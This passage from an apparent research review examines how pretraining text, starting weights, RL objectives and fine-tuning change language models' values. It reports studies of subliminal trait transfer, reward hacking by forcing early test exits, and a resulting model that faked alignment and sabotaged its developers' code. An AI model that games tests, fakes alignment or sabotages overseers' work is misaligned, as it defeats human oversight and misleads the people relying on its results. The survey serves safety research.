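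The experiment measured people's opinions. The 240 participants predicted the moral verdicts of either Talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who predicted Talkie's verdicts, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who predicted GPT-5.5's. Talkie evidently struck participants as having a different outlook, although its style and lesser ability may have contributed to that impression.

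Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from Talkie only in its cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models of the same size with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, which comes closer to isolating the cutoff date. Giving these models the same moral questions and the same exam would show how far their values and errors change together as the cutoff moves.

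Modern values can also get into a historical model. Luo and colleagues note that the usual ways of turning a base model into an assistant bring in modern habits, because other AI models write or score the answers. They limited TypewriterLM's training answers to words found in passages written before 1913, apart from some common function words. Knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 still leaked into the model, because its corpus included late volumes of a series that began before 1913. Their tests can detect leaked knowledge of events like this, but not modern attitudes.

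*Chronologic* (2026) raises a separate doubt about whether a model of historical texts is a model of the minds that wrote them. Historians need to know this, but a developer choosing models for a panel only needs to know whether a model behaves differently from the others. Talkie probably does, likely because the books it was trained on lack modern views on marriage and punishment as well as modern science. A developer who wants different errors from different text would do better with corpora that differ in subject matter but have a similar outlook, if such corpora exist.

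### Starting weights

Two models with the same architecture can start from different weights (parameters), and a strange finding suggests that this difference affects how values pass from one model to another.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers alone. When the teacher was told to love owls, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before. In a more worrying case, the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Students fine-tuned on its numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

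The trait usually passed only when teacher and student were copies of the same model. For instance, training Alibaba's Qwen on numbers generated by one of OpenAI's small models had little effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, but Cloud and colleagues report that both started from the same weights.

A short argument explains why the starting point should matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. On any given input, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student now learns to copy the teacher's outputs on that input, gradient descent moves its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's, take the product of the two:

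Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student in the teacher's direction or not at all. If the teacher took a gradient descent step towards loving owls, the student's step also brings it closer to loving owls or leaves it where it was. If the student starts from different weights, its J is a different matrix, and the product can be positive or negative.

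The argument holds for small steps and gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In practice, a student also learns from text sampled from the teacher rather than from the teacher's exact outputs. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the later explanation in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which attributes the effect in language models to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the GPT results involved LoRA. If that explanation is right, developers who retrain all of a model's weights face less risk of subliminal learning.

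Different starting weights also don't prevent every side effect. Most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues built with a small Qwen model had the same effect on Llama models, which Meta trained separately. Those datasets presumably contain something any language model can learn, such as an apologetic tone, whereas the effect of the owl numbers seems to depend on details of one network.

A panel of models that share a base model therefore faces a risk that doesn't show up in exam scores. If one member picks up a bad tendency and then writes training data for another, the tendency could spread through text that looks harmless to every reviewer. Members with unrelated starting weights would be better protected. But subliminal learning passes on values that a teacher model already has. It doesn't show whether two models that start from different weights and learn from the same data would develop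 different values.

### Architecture is untested

No published experiment seems to have changed only a language model's architecture and then measured its values. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon's Mamba model with its transformer, but they looked at errors rather than values. The Qwen and Llama models that picked up the same side effects were all transformers.

Developers who vary architecture to get different errors have no data yet on what happens to values. Architecture may matter little, since a network gets its picture of good and bad conduct from what it reads, or a Mamba model, which keeps a running summary of its input, may generalize differently from a transformer. To find out, a researcher could adapt the four-model experiment on text about AI by training a transformer and a Mamba model on identical text, fine-tuning them identically, and comparing both their exam errors and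 their answers to the 4,174 questions.

### What the objective rewards

In reinforcement learning, developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from where it started. Write r(y) for the reward that answer y earns and β for the weight of the penalty. The ideal outcome of training is then a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/β). Now take any trait s, such as a score of 1 for answers that flatter the user and 0 for the rest. Its average changes by

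Cov(s, e^(r/β)) / mean of e^(r/β)

where the covariance and the mean are both over the original model's answers. A trait becomes more common if the answers that have it tend to earn more. If it has nothing to do with the reward, it stays as it was.

Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 30% of its attempts, passes the tests by cheating in 10%, and fails in 60%. Passing earns a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and β is 0.2. After ideal training, the model solves the task honestly in 74% of attempts and cheats in 25%. On a harder task that it never solves honestly but passes by cheating in 10% of attempts, cheating rises to 94%. A habit of writing tidy comments that is equally common in passing and failing attempts doesn't change.

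Mathematics problems are closer to the case of the tidy comments. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer is right, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how much such training can reduce a model's safety when moving away from the original model is penalized, and conditions under which it doesn't reduce safety at all. In the paper's experiments, the models got better at reasoning while their scores on five adversarial safety benchmarks held steady or improved. The formula predicts this result if solving an equation correctly is unrelated to refusing to help a criminal.

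This is some of the best evidence that a developer can change competence without changing values. However, the benchmarks mainly test whether a model complies with harmful requests and could easily miss a new tendency to mislead the user. An improvement in average accuracy also doesn't show that the model's errors became less like those of other models.

The result also depends on a reward that is hard to earn dishonestly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the opposite case, where a model could earn a high score without doing the task, which is called "reward hacking". They took a pretrained model, trained it on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, and then gave it reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the model could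 cheat on them. One cheat was to make the program exit early with a signal that the testing software treats as success.

As the model learned to cheat, its scores on all of the researchers' misalignment tests got worse. It pretended to hold its developers' values while reasoning about other goals, and it cooperated with people who had harmful plans. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. After safety training on chat-style requests, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent, using tools over many steps, so testing its values only in conversation would have missed the problem.

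Reading about cheating was not enough to cause the misconduct, since preventing the model from cheating during training largely prevented the rest of it. The reward was not enough either, because the misconduct also fell sharply when the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. The formula gives the ideal outcome only for the tasks the model practises, where it predicts more cheating. It can't explain why a model that had learned to fool a test would also sabotage a research project.

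Together, the two studies suggest that knowing a model was trained with reinforcement learning on code is not enough to predict a shift in its values. A developer also needs to know whether misconduct can earn the reward, which depends on how well the tests are written.

### Demonstrations and preferences

Most assistants also go through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and preference optimization, in which it learns from choices that a person or another model made between pairs of answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how each stage changed the positions models take on 11 contested topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change.

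The researchers started with four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. At intervals during training, each model answered each of 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer's stance on the topic was supportive, opposed or neutral. The researchers also judged 100 answers themselves and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI chatbot that tended to avoid taking sides. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts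 matched the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. The models' positions changed without a drop in their scores on standard benchmarks.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference optimization to two popular collections of preferences, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that this changed values little or not at all, but their figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. One method, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate change. The immigration shift is slightly larger than the shift from Alpaca that they present as an effect of supervised fine-tuning. It would be safer to conclude that preference optimization changed values less than supervised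 fine-tuning did on most topics and for most methods.

They suspected that preference optimization had so little effect because the two answers in a typical pair differ in style and length but take much the same position. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They always labeled the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference between the resulting models had to come from the preferences or the method.

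With supportive answers preferred, the smaller Llama model's probability of supporting immigration changed as follows:

- PPO, which trains a separate reward model and penalizes departures from the starting model, produced no change.
- SimPO, which stops pushing once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin, raised it by 0.15.
- DPO, which directly raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, raised it by 0.53.

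DPO worked less well when the preferred answers opposed immigration, a position the model seldom took beforehand. It shifted the model toward that position but didn't make it the model's usual answer.

This is the clearest evidence that the objective can affect values by itself, because only the method differed, not the starting model or the data. Settings within a method also matter. The model moved further when the researchers weakened PPO's penalty, so the result doesn't show that PPO always preserves values. A position on immigration is also a narrow kind of value. Bhatia and colleagues mention a later report in which Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety behaviour, with supervised fine-tuning causing most of the change.

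Preference optimization can change how a model treats its user even when it doesn't change the model's political positions. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a Llama model that Meta had already trained as an assistant and trained it further on preferences from up to 1,500 people in 75 countries. One version learned from everyone's preferences together, and another also adapted to each person. Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of these people talked to both versions, the original model, and a version with a description of the user in its prompt. They didn't know which was which.

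The participants preferred the two fine-tuned versions. GPT-5.4 then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, by 0.50 points. It raised relationship-seeking, in which the model acts like a friend and claims shared experiences, by 0.63. The same training also made the answers more concrete, raising specificity by 0.46.

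These shifts are modest, and length may account for some of them. The fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, which leave more room for flattery, and Kirk and colleagues didn't adjust this comparison for length. They did adjust for length when they looked at what people liked, and found that each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100. Because people reward flattery a little, training on their preferences produces more of it.

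The findings of Bhatia's group and Kirk's group are therefore compatible. In both studies, a trait changed to the extent that it distinguished the preferred answers from the rest. In common preference data, the preferred and rejected answers seldom differ in their position on abortion, but the preferred answer tends to agree more with the user. A developer can check for such differences before training by scoring both answers in each pair for the traits that matter and comparing the scores. Excessive agreement is a serious fault in a model that will review other models' work, even if training hasn't changed its score on a political questionnaire.

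| Lever | Measured effect on values | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text about AI | Examples of good conduct cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, but gave no protection against harmful fine-tuning | Fairly strong for small models; one run per variant |
| Pretraining text from another era | Old-fashioned verdicts on a few moral questions | Weak; the models compared differ in many other ways |
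| Starting weights | Hidden traits pass mainly between models that share them | Moderate; the role of LoRA is in dispute |
| Architecture alone | Not measured | None |
| Rewards that are hard to earn by cheating | Safety scores hold or improve | Moderate; the tests mostly cover harmful requests |
| Rewards that cheating can earn | Deception and sabotage on unrelated tasks | Fairly strong; realistic tasks, but from one company |
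| Supervised fine-tuning data | Models take on the positions common in the data | Fairly strong; four models and two datasets |
| Preference optimization | Small to moderate shifts in position with common data, up to 0.53 with opposed answers; slightly more sycophancy | Fairly strong for the direction; the size depends on method and settings |

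## Why a narrow change in training spreads to values

Several of the training changes described so far altered a model's answers on subjects that weren't in the training data. A network doesn't keep separate weights for separate subjects, so adjusting the weights to fit one example can change the answer to another. Researchers disagree about why these changes so often affect a model's values. The reason matters to developers who want to teach a skill with data that seems unrelated to conduct.

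### How one example changes the answer to another

As a model reads text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers, or a direction in the space of activations, that goes with some property of the text, such as sarcasm. Texts about different subjects can share features.

Training on an example adjusts the weights to make its answer, a, more likely. For a small step of size η, the effect on another answer, b, is approximately

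change in log p(b) = η × (∇log p(a) · ∇log p(b))

Here ∇log p(a) is the list of rates at which the log-probability of a changes with each weight. If the product is positive, training on a also makes b more likely. This tends to happen when the same features influence both answers.

Suppose a model's tendency to answer carelessly is the sum of the weights on a request's features. Each request has one feature for its topic and one that all requests for help share. The model is trained on careless answers about databases and web pages, and each example raises its topic's weight and the shared weight by the same amount. Because examples on both topics raise the shared weight, it rises twice as fast as either topic weight. Once each topic weight has risen by 1, the model's tendency to be careless has risen by 3 on the two training topics and by 2 on medicine, which was not in the training data.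 With ten training topics, the increase on medicine would be ten-elevenths of the increase on the training topics.

Confining the change to the training topics would take a larger adjustment. Raising each topic weight by 3 and leaving the shared weight alone has the same effect on databases and web pages, but the squared changes add up to 18 instead of 6. Real models seem to behave similarly. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a finding that general misalignment is more stable than misalignment on one subject and requires a smaller change to the weights.

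In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code given an educational purpose, using Qwen2.5-14B. For 75 groups of unrelated questions, Nadaf calculated how much each update would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. The insecure-code update raised it more in 69% of the groups. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two updates shared, and an update from harmless chat data pointed towards misaligned answers more strongly than the insecure-code update did. Most of the first step's effect therefore comes from training on any real text. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than those trained on the educational version, so Qwen2.5-14B didn't reproduce the contrast Betley's group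 found in GPT-4o.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Everyone in this debate accepts that examples share features. They disagree about which features matter and what training does to them.

According to the persona explanation, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning strengthens whichever kind would have written the fine-tuning data. A person who hides security holes in a client's code would probably give bad advice on other subjects too.

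According to the erosion explanation, fine-tuning weakens the effects of earlier safety training without teaching the model anything new about how to behave. Tendencies from before the safety training then reappear.

According to the overlap explanation, the spread is ordinary generalization and doesn't have to involve a character. The model learns a new way to respond to the training requests, and it responds the same way to other requests to the extent that it represents them similarly.

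| | Persona | Erosion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data, in a model without safety training | Still causes misalignment | Changes little | Still causes misalignment |
| Correct, harmless data | Changes little | Causes some misalignment | Spreads whatever habits the answers contain |
| Questions most affected | Those where character shows | Those where safety training had changed the answer | Those that the model represents most like the training data |

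### Finding a character inside a network

The best-known evidence for personas comes from OpenAI's researchers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once.

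The researchers compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. They then steered GPT-4o with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it wrote. Ten features stood out for producing misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

The researchers interpreted the features by looking at the texts that activated them most. The strongest feature, which they called "toxic persona", activated most on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others activated on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature alone also distinguished every misaligned model from every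 aligned one in the comparison.

The feature could reveal a problem before the test questions did. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the feature's activation rose noticeably with as little as 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples reached 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code.

Reinforcement learning produced similar results in o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The model received only a score from a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, so it had no text by a misaligned author to copy. It still became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned characters such as a "bad boy persona". This suggests that the model could already draw on such characters before this training.

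*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models almost back to their original rates of such answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Because most villains in fiction are human, this could explain why Tice's group got no protection against harmful fine-tuning by removing most documents about AI from pretraining.

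In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits the researcher names. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for the trait of evil. The model answers under a system prompt (standing instructions) that makes it evil and under another that makes it kind. Subtracting the activations for the kind answers from those for the evil answers gives the persona vector. The Anthropic researchers showed that narrow fine-tuning moves a model along such vectors.

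A developer can use a persona vector to measure how far training has moved a model along a trait. For activations h and a vector v of length 1, the dot product h · v gives the position along the trait, and the developer can compare its average before and after training. But this only works for traits that someone thought to name. A sparse autoencoder can reveal an unexpected trait, though somebody still has to interpret the features and show that they affect behaviour.

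The evil and kind answers also differ in content, which could influence the vector. Nadaf avoided this by having the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in activations had to come from the description. The resulting directions for code and three other domains overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. The model had this shared structure before any harmful fine-tuning.

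In the one model Nadaf tested, blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking them throughout fine-tuning also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained on, so this may have kept it from learning to be a bad adviser on any subject. Blocking them only after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misalignment.

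Steering experiments show that these directions can cause and suppress misalignment, but not that training works by inferring what kind of person wrote the data. In OpenAI's models, training on obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any model's misaligned behavior, so there isn't a single evil character behind it.

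### How much is erosion?

The simplest way to test whether the misalignment comes from losing safety training is to fine-tune a model that never had any. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary ones, so safety training may give some protection.

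This rules out the loss of refusal training as the whole explanation, but a helpful-only model still has a helpful character that fine-tuning could damage. A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked for features that had become weaker in misaligned models. Reactivating some of them made the models behave well again, although suppressing many of the same features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened features connected with safety and with the assistant's identity. Fine-tuning may therefore misalign a model partly by removing its good character, as well as by giving it a bad one.

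*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) discusses another kind of damage, in which the model gets worse at keeping its characters distinct. Costa and Vicente propose training a model on harmful data while also requiring it to answer questionnaires as the original did when playing each character. If the assistant still turned bad, a change of character would be enough to explain it, without a general collapse. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on data written in a particular character changes behavior consistently across settings while preserving general abilities, which fits a change of character better than wholesale damage.

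The base model's tendencies explain only a small part of which questions a misaligned model does badly on. If erosion simply exposed the base model, both models should do badly on the same questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested this for several fine-tuned models, using 1,414 ordinary user questions and 320 questions about harm. The correlation between the fine-tuned and base models' harmlessness scores averaged about 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

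The best evidence for erosion comes from harmless data. Qi's group showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. *In-Training Defenses* notes that harmless data can also cause emergent misalignment, though far less than malicious data does. Erosion may therefore cause a little misalignment in almost any fine-tuning, and something in the content of bad data may add much more.

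### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is less mysterious than talk of evil personas suggests. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and had GPT-5.4 score the models' answers to 822 user prompts for evil. They also recorded how the original models represented each prompt, and calculated its distance from the average representation of the training data:

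distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations

The fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. A developer could calculate these distances before training to help predict where a shift will appear.

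The figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts before correlating them, and reported the best-performing layer of each network. In a related test, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation.

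A prompt's distance from the training data may also be a proxy for how open-ended the prompt is. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data. Such prompts also leave more room for malice. A request for a poem, for example, leaves more than a request for a translation. The insecure-code data showed no similarly strong link between distance and open-endedness, so open-endedness can't explain every case.

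The form of the data had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice and other examples as code, or the reverse, while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. This suggests that training doesn't work only by revealing the author's character, although a bad adviser may be easier to recognize in conversation than in a programming function.

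Li and colleagues also told the original models to act evil and found no consistent relation between distance and misconduct. The correlation averaged −0.08 across four models, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. However, the correlations behind that average ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another. A persona acquired through fine-tuning might also appear mainly when a request resembles the training data, much as Betley's model behaved well unless it was given a trigger phrase. The result is evidence against a persona that is equally evil in every context, which the persona explanation doesn't require.

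Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the subject of a request from its task. They made a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), and trained models on bad answers from one cell at a time. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another subject than to another task on the same subject. A model trained to give bad medical tutoring was therefore more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when summarizing medical texts.

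Their second experiment had no moral content. They trained a small model from scratch on sequences in an artificial language, where each task had two equally good answers, such as the first or last step of the sequence. They first trained it to give one kind of answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the other kind in a single cell. The new habit spread to other cells, especially those with similar tasks. It spread further from tasks the model had already learned well, though that comparison covers only six tasks.

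A change in behaviour can therefore spread even when there is no character to infer. Character may still matter in ordinary language, where a feature such as "this speaker is malicious" may be relevant to almost every task. A persona feature could be one that an especially wide range of tasks share, which would make the persona explanation a special case of overlap.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that models usually became more broadly misaligned as their error on the training data fell. Using one model and one dataset of risky financial advice, they tried several learning-rate schedules, which set the size of the training steps. They were looking for one that would teach the advice equally well but leave the model better aligned overall, but all the schedules gave similar results. This gives little reason to expect that adjusting the learning rate will limit the spread, though other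 changes to training might.

### Shared parts and separate parts

If different datasets make a model misaligned through the same internal parts, a developer might be able to monitor those parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, by how much each pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Random top fives would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

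The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Misaligned answers after training on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, so the replacement hadn't simply broken the models. But Haseeb and Tahir used only nine test prompts. All three datasets also consist of advice, so the heads may be specific to giving bad advice.

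Li and colleagues found evidence that different kinds of bad data can cause misalignment in different ways. After training an Olmo model on each dataset, they calculated the direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. The medical and financial directions were similar (cosine 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. A monitor built from one kind of bad data could therefore miss misalignment caused by another. Nadaf found an overlap between code and advice, but in a different model and before fine-tuning.

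Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that moral judgments overlap with judgments of other kinds of quality in language models. They took 17 descriptions of good and bad acts, wrote versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors, and asked people and models to rate the sentences for morality and for grammar. People's two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children and 9.29 to a grammatical sentence about paying for clean water.

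The same problem appeared with prices. When the researchers added an irrelevant object, such as a watch, to each description, Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with actual prices. The effect varied widely between models. The proprietary models kept grammar separate from morality, though some confused morality with price. Model size didn't predict the confusion. Suppressing the moral direction inside a model repaired it.

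The influence ran mainly from morality to the other ratings. This is direct evidence that a model's values can affect its errors, since a reviewer that marks down correct grammar because the content is immoral has made a mistake. Cho and colleagues didn't test whether training a model to judge grammar would change its moral judgments. It might do so if the training altered the moral features the model was using to judge grammar.

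Other behaviors are easier to isolate. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled selected weights and tested what models could still do. The ability to produce harmful responses depended on a small set of weights. Different types of harm shared much of this set, while ordinary skills relied largely on other weights. Models that could no longer produce harmful material could mostly still recognize it and explain why it was harmful. This separation was clearer in models with alignment training than in base models, so alignment training may partly cause it.

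Emergent misalignment depended on a different small set of weights from the one behind harmful responses. Disabling the weights behind harmful responses didn't prevent emergent misalignment, which suggests that a model's willingness to help with harm is separate from its tendency to volunteer harmful responses. Betley's comparison with the jailbroken model had also indicated this. When Orgad and colleagues disabled the weights behind emergent misalignment before fine-tuning, models still learned the narrow behaviour but spread it less to other subjects. This is more encouraging than Nadaf's result, where the narrow behaviour disappeared too.

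The separation isn't perfect. Models without the harmful-response weights followed instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless questions about finance. Disabling weights also shows only that a behaviour needs them, and they may produce it together with parts of the network that serve many other purposes. The same method could not separate factual knowledge, so a developer shouldn't assume that every skill or value has its own set of weights.

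### Skill data with no sign of character

Suppose a developer wants one AI reviewer on a panel to make different errors from the others, so they fine-tune it on several thousand correct, plainly written analyses of chemical reactions. The analyses contain no bad advice and no obvious clue about the writer's character.

If the persona explanation is right, the reviewer's values should change little, because the assistant's existing character could have written the same analyses. The danger is that the training data contains an unnoticed clue to a different character, such as the old bird names in the Audubon data. Measuring persona features before and after training might reveal the problem.

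If erosion is responsible, even perfect data does some damage. The damage should depend more on the amount of training than on its subject, so training on a similar amount of ordinary text would do about as much harm.

If the spread comes from overlap, training on the analyses can change a model's values even if the analyses don't reveal a character or damage earlier training. For example, the analyses might all give a firm verdict without mentioning uncertainty, which is fine when every verdict is correct. A reviewer that learned this habit might also stop mentioning uncertainty about a medical report. The effect should be largest on tasks that resemble the training task.

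Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues came close to testing such data. They collected chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and trained models on either the answer with the most votes or the answer with the fewest. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the unpopular answers caused more. The writer's character alone wouldn't easily explain why good answers caused misalignment, and erosion alone wouldn't easily explain the difference between the datasets, so a combination of erosion and something in the content fits better. But popular answers on a public forum can still be curt or condescending, so the writer's character may have contributed to their effect too. Training on the same answers rewritten in a neutral style would show how much of the effect comes from their tone.

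## Methods for changing skills while holding values fixed

A developer who fine-tunes a reviewer on chemistry has several ways to protect its values. The developer can drop or rewrite risky examples, add instructions to them, penalize unwanted changes, or limit which weights the training alters. The developer can also let values drift and correct them afterwards by giving every model on the panel the same value training. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on one model at a time, with one measure of safety and one of skill. A panel also needs its members to keep making different errors, which these experiments did not measure.

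### Choosing or rewriting the examples

The most direct defence is to remove the training examples that would change a model's values. Qi's group found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a filter for this problem in *DataShield*. They found that the fine-tuned model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but has become more compliant.

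The filter starts from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Contrasting the two sets of answers gives a compliance direction, v, in the same way as for a persona vector. An example's score is then

score = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

where h is the average activation over an answer, in the layer that best distinguishes compliance from refusal. A high score means that the example would pull the model towards compliance. To save time, the researchers estimate the activation for the model's own answer from the last token of the request. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor.

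One study took 10,000 examples from the Alpaca collection, dropped the 20% with the highest scores and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a direct harmful request.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After all the data | After the filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
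| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

The filter removed most of the increase, but two of the models still gave harmful answers almost three times as often as before. Having less data doesn't explain the improvement, because a rival filter that dropped as many examples left Llama 3.1 at 58%. The filter did less on the Dolly collection, where Llama 3 still gave harmful answers 60% of the time, down from 79%. The Dolly figures need some caution, because several of those for Llama 3 and Qwen match to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying mistake.

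Filtering also changes which skills a model is trained on. In Dolly, for all three models, the high-scoring examples tended to be long answers to open-ended requests, while the low-scoring ones were more often classification or finding facts in a passage. One high-scoring answer explained how to fake a fever with a light bulb to get out of school, but another was a harmless reflection on parenting. If a developer filtered the data for every model on a panel, the models might all get less training on the same kind of task, and their errors could become more alike. The score covers only compliance, so data that made a model dishonest could pass the filter.

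Rewriting training examples avoids having to remove a whole kind of task from the data. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training a model to be warm can also make it easier to talk into harmful answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the assistant was warm but calming. Training on the rewritten conversations improved both safety measures in four models and made their answers warmer. Rewriting only the users' messages made the models safer but no warmer.

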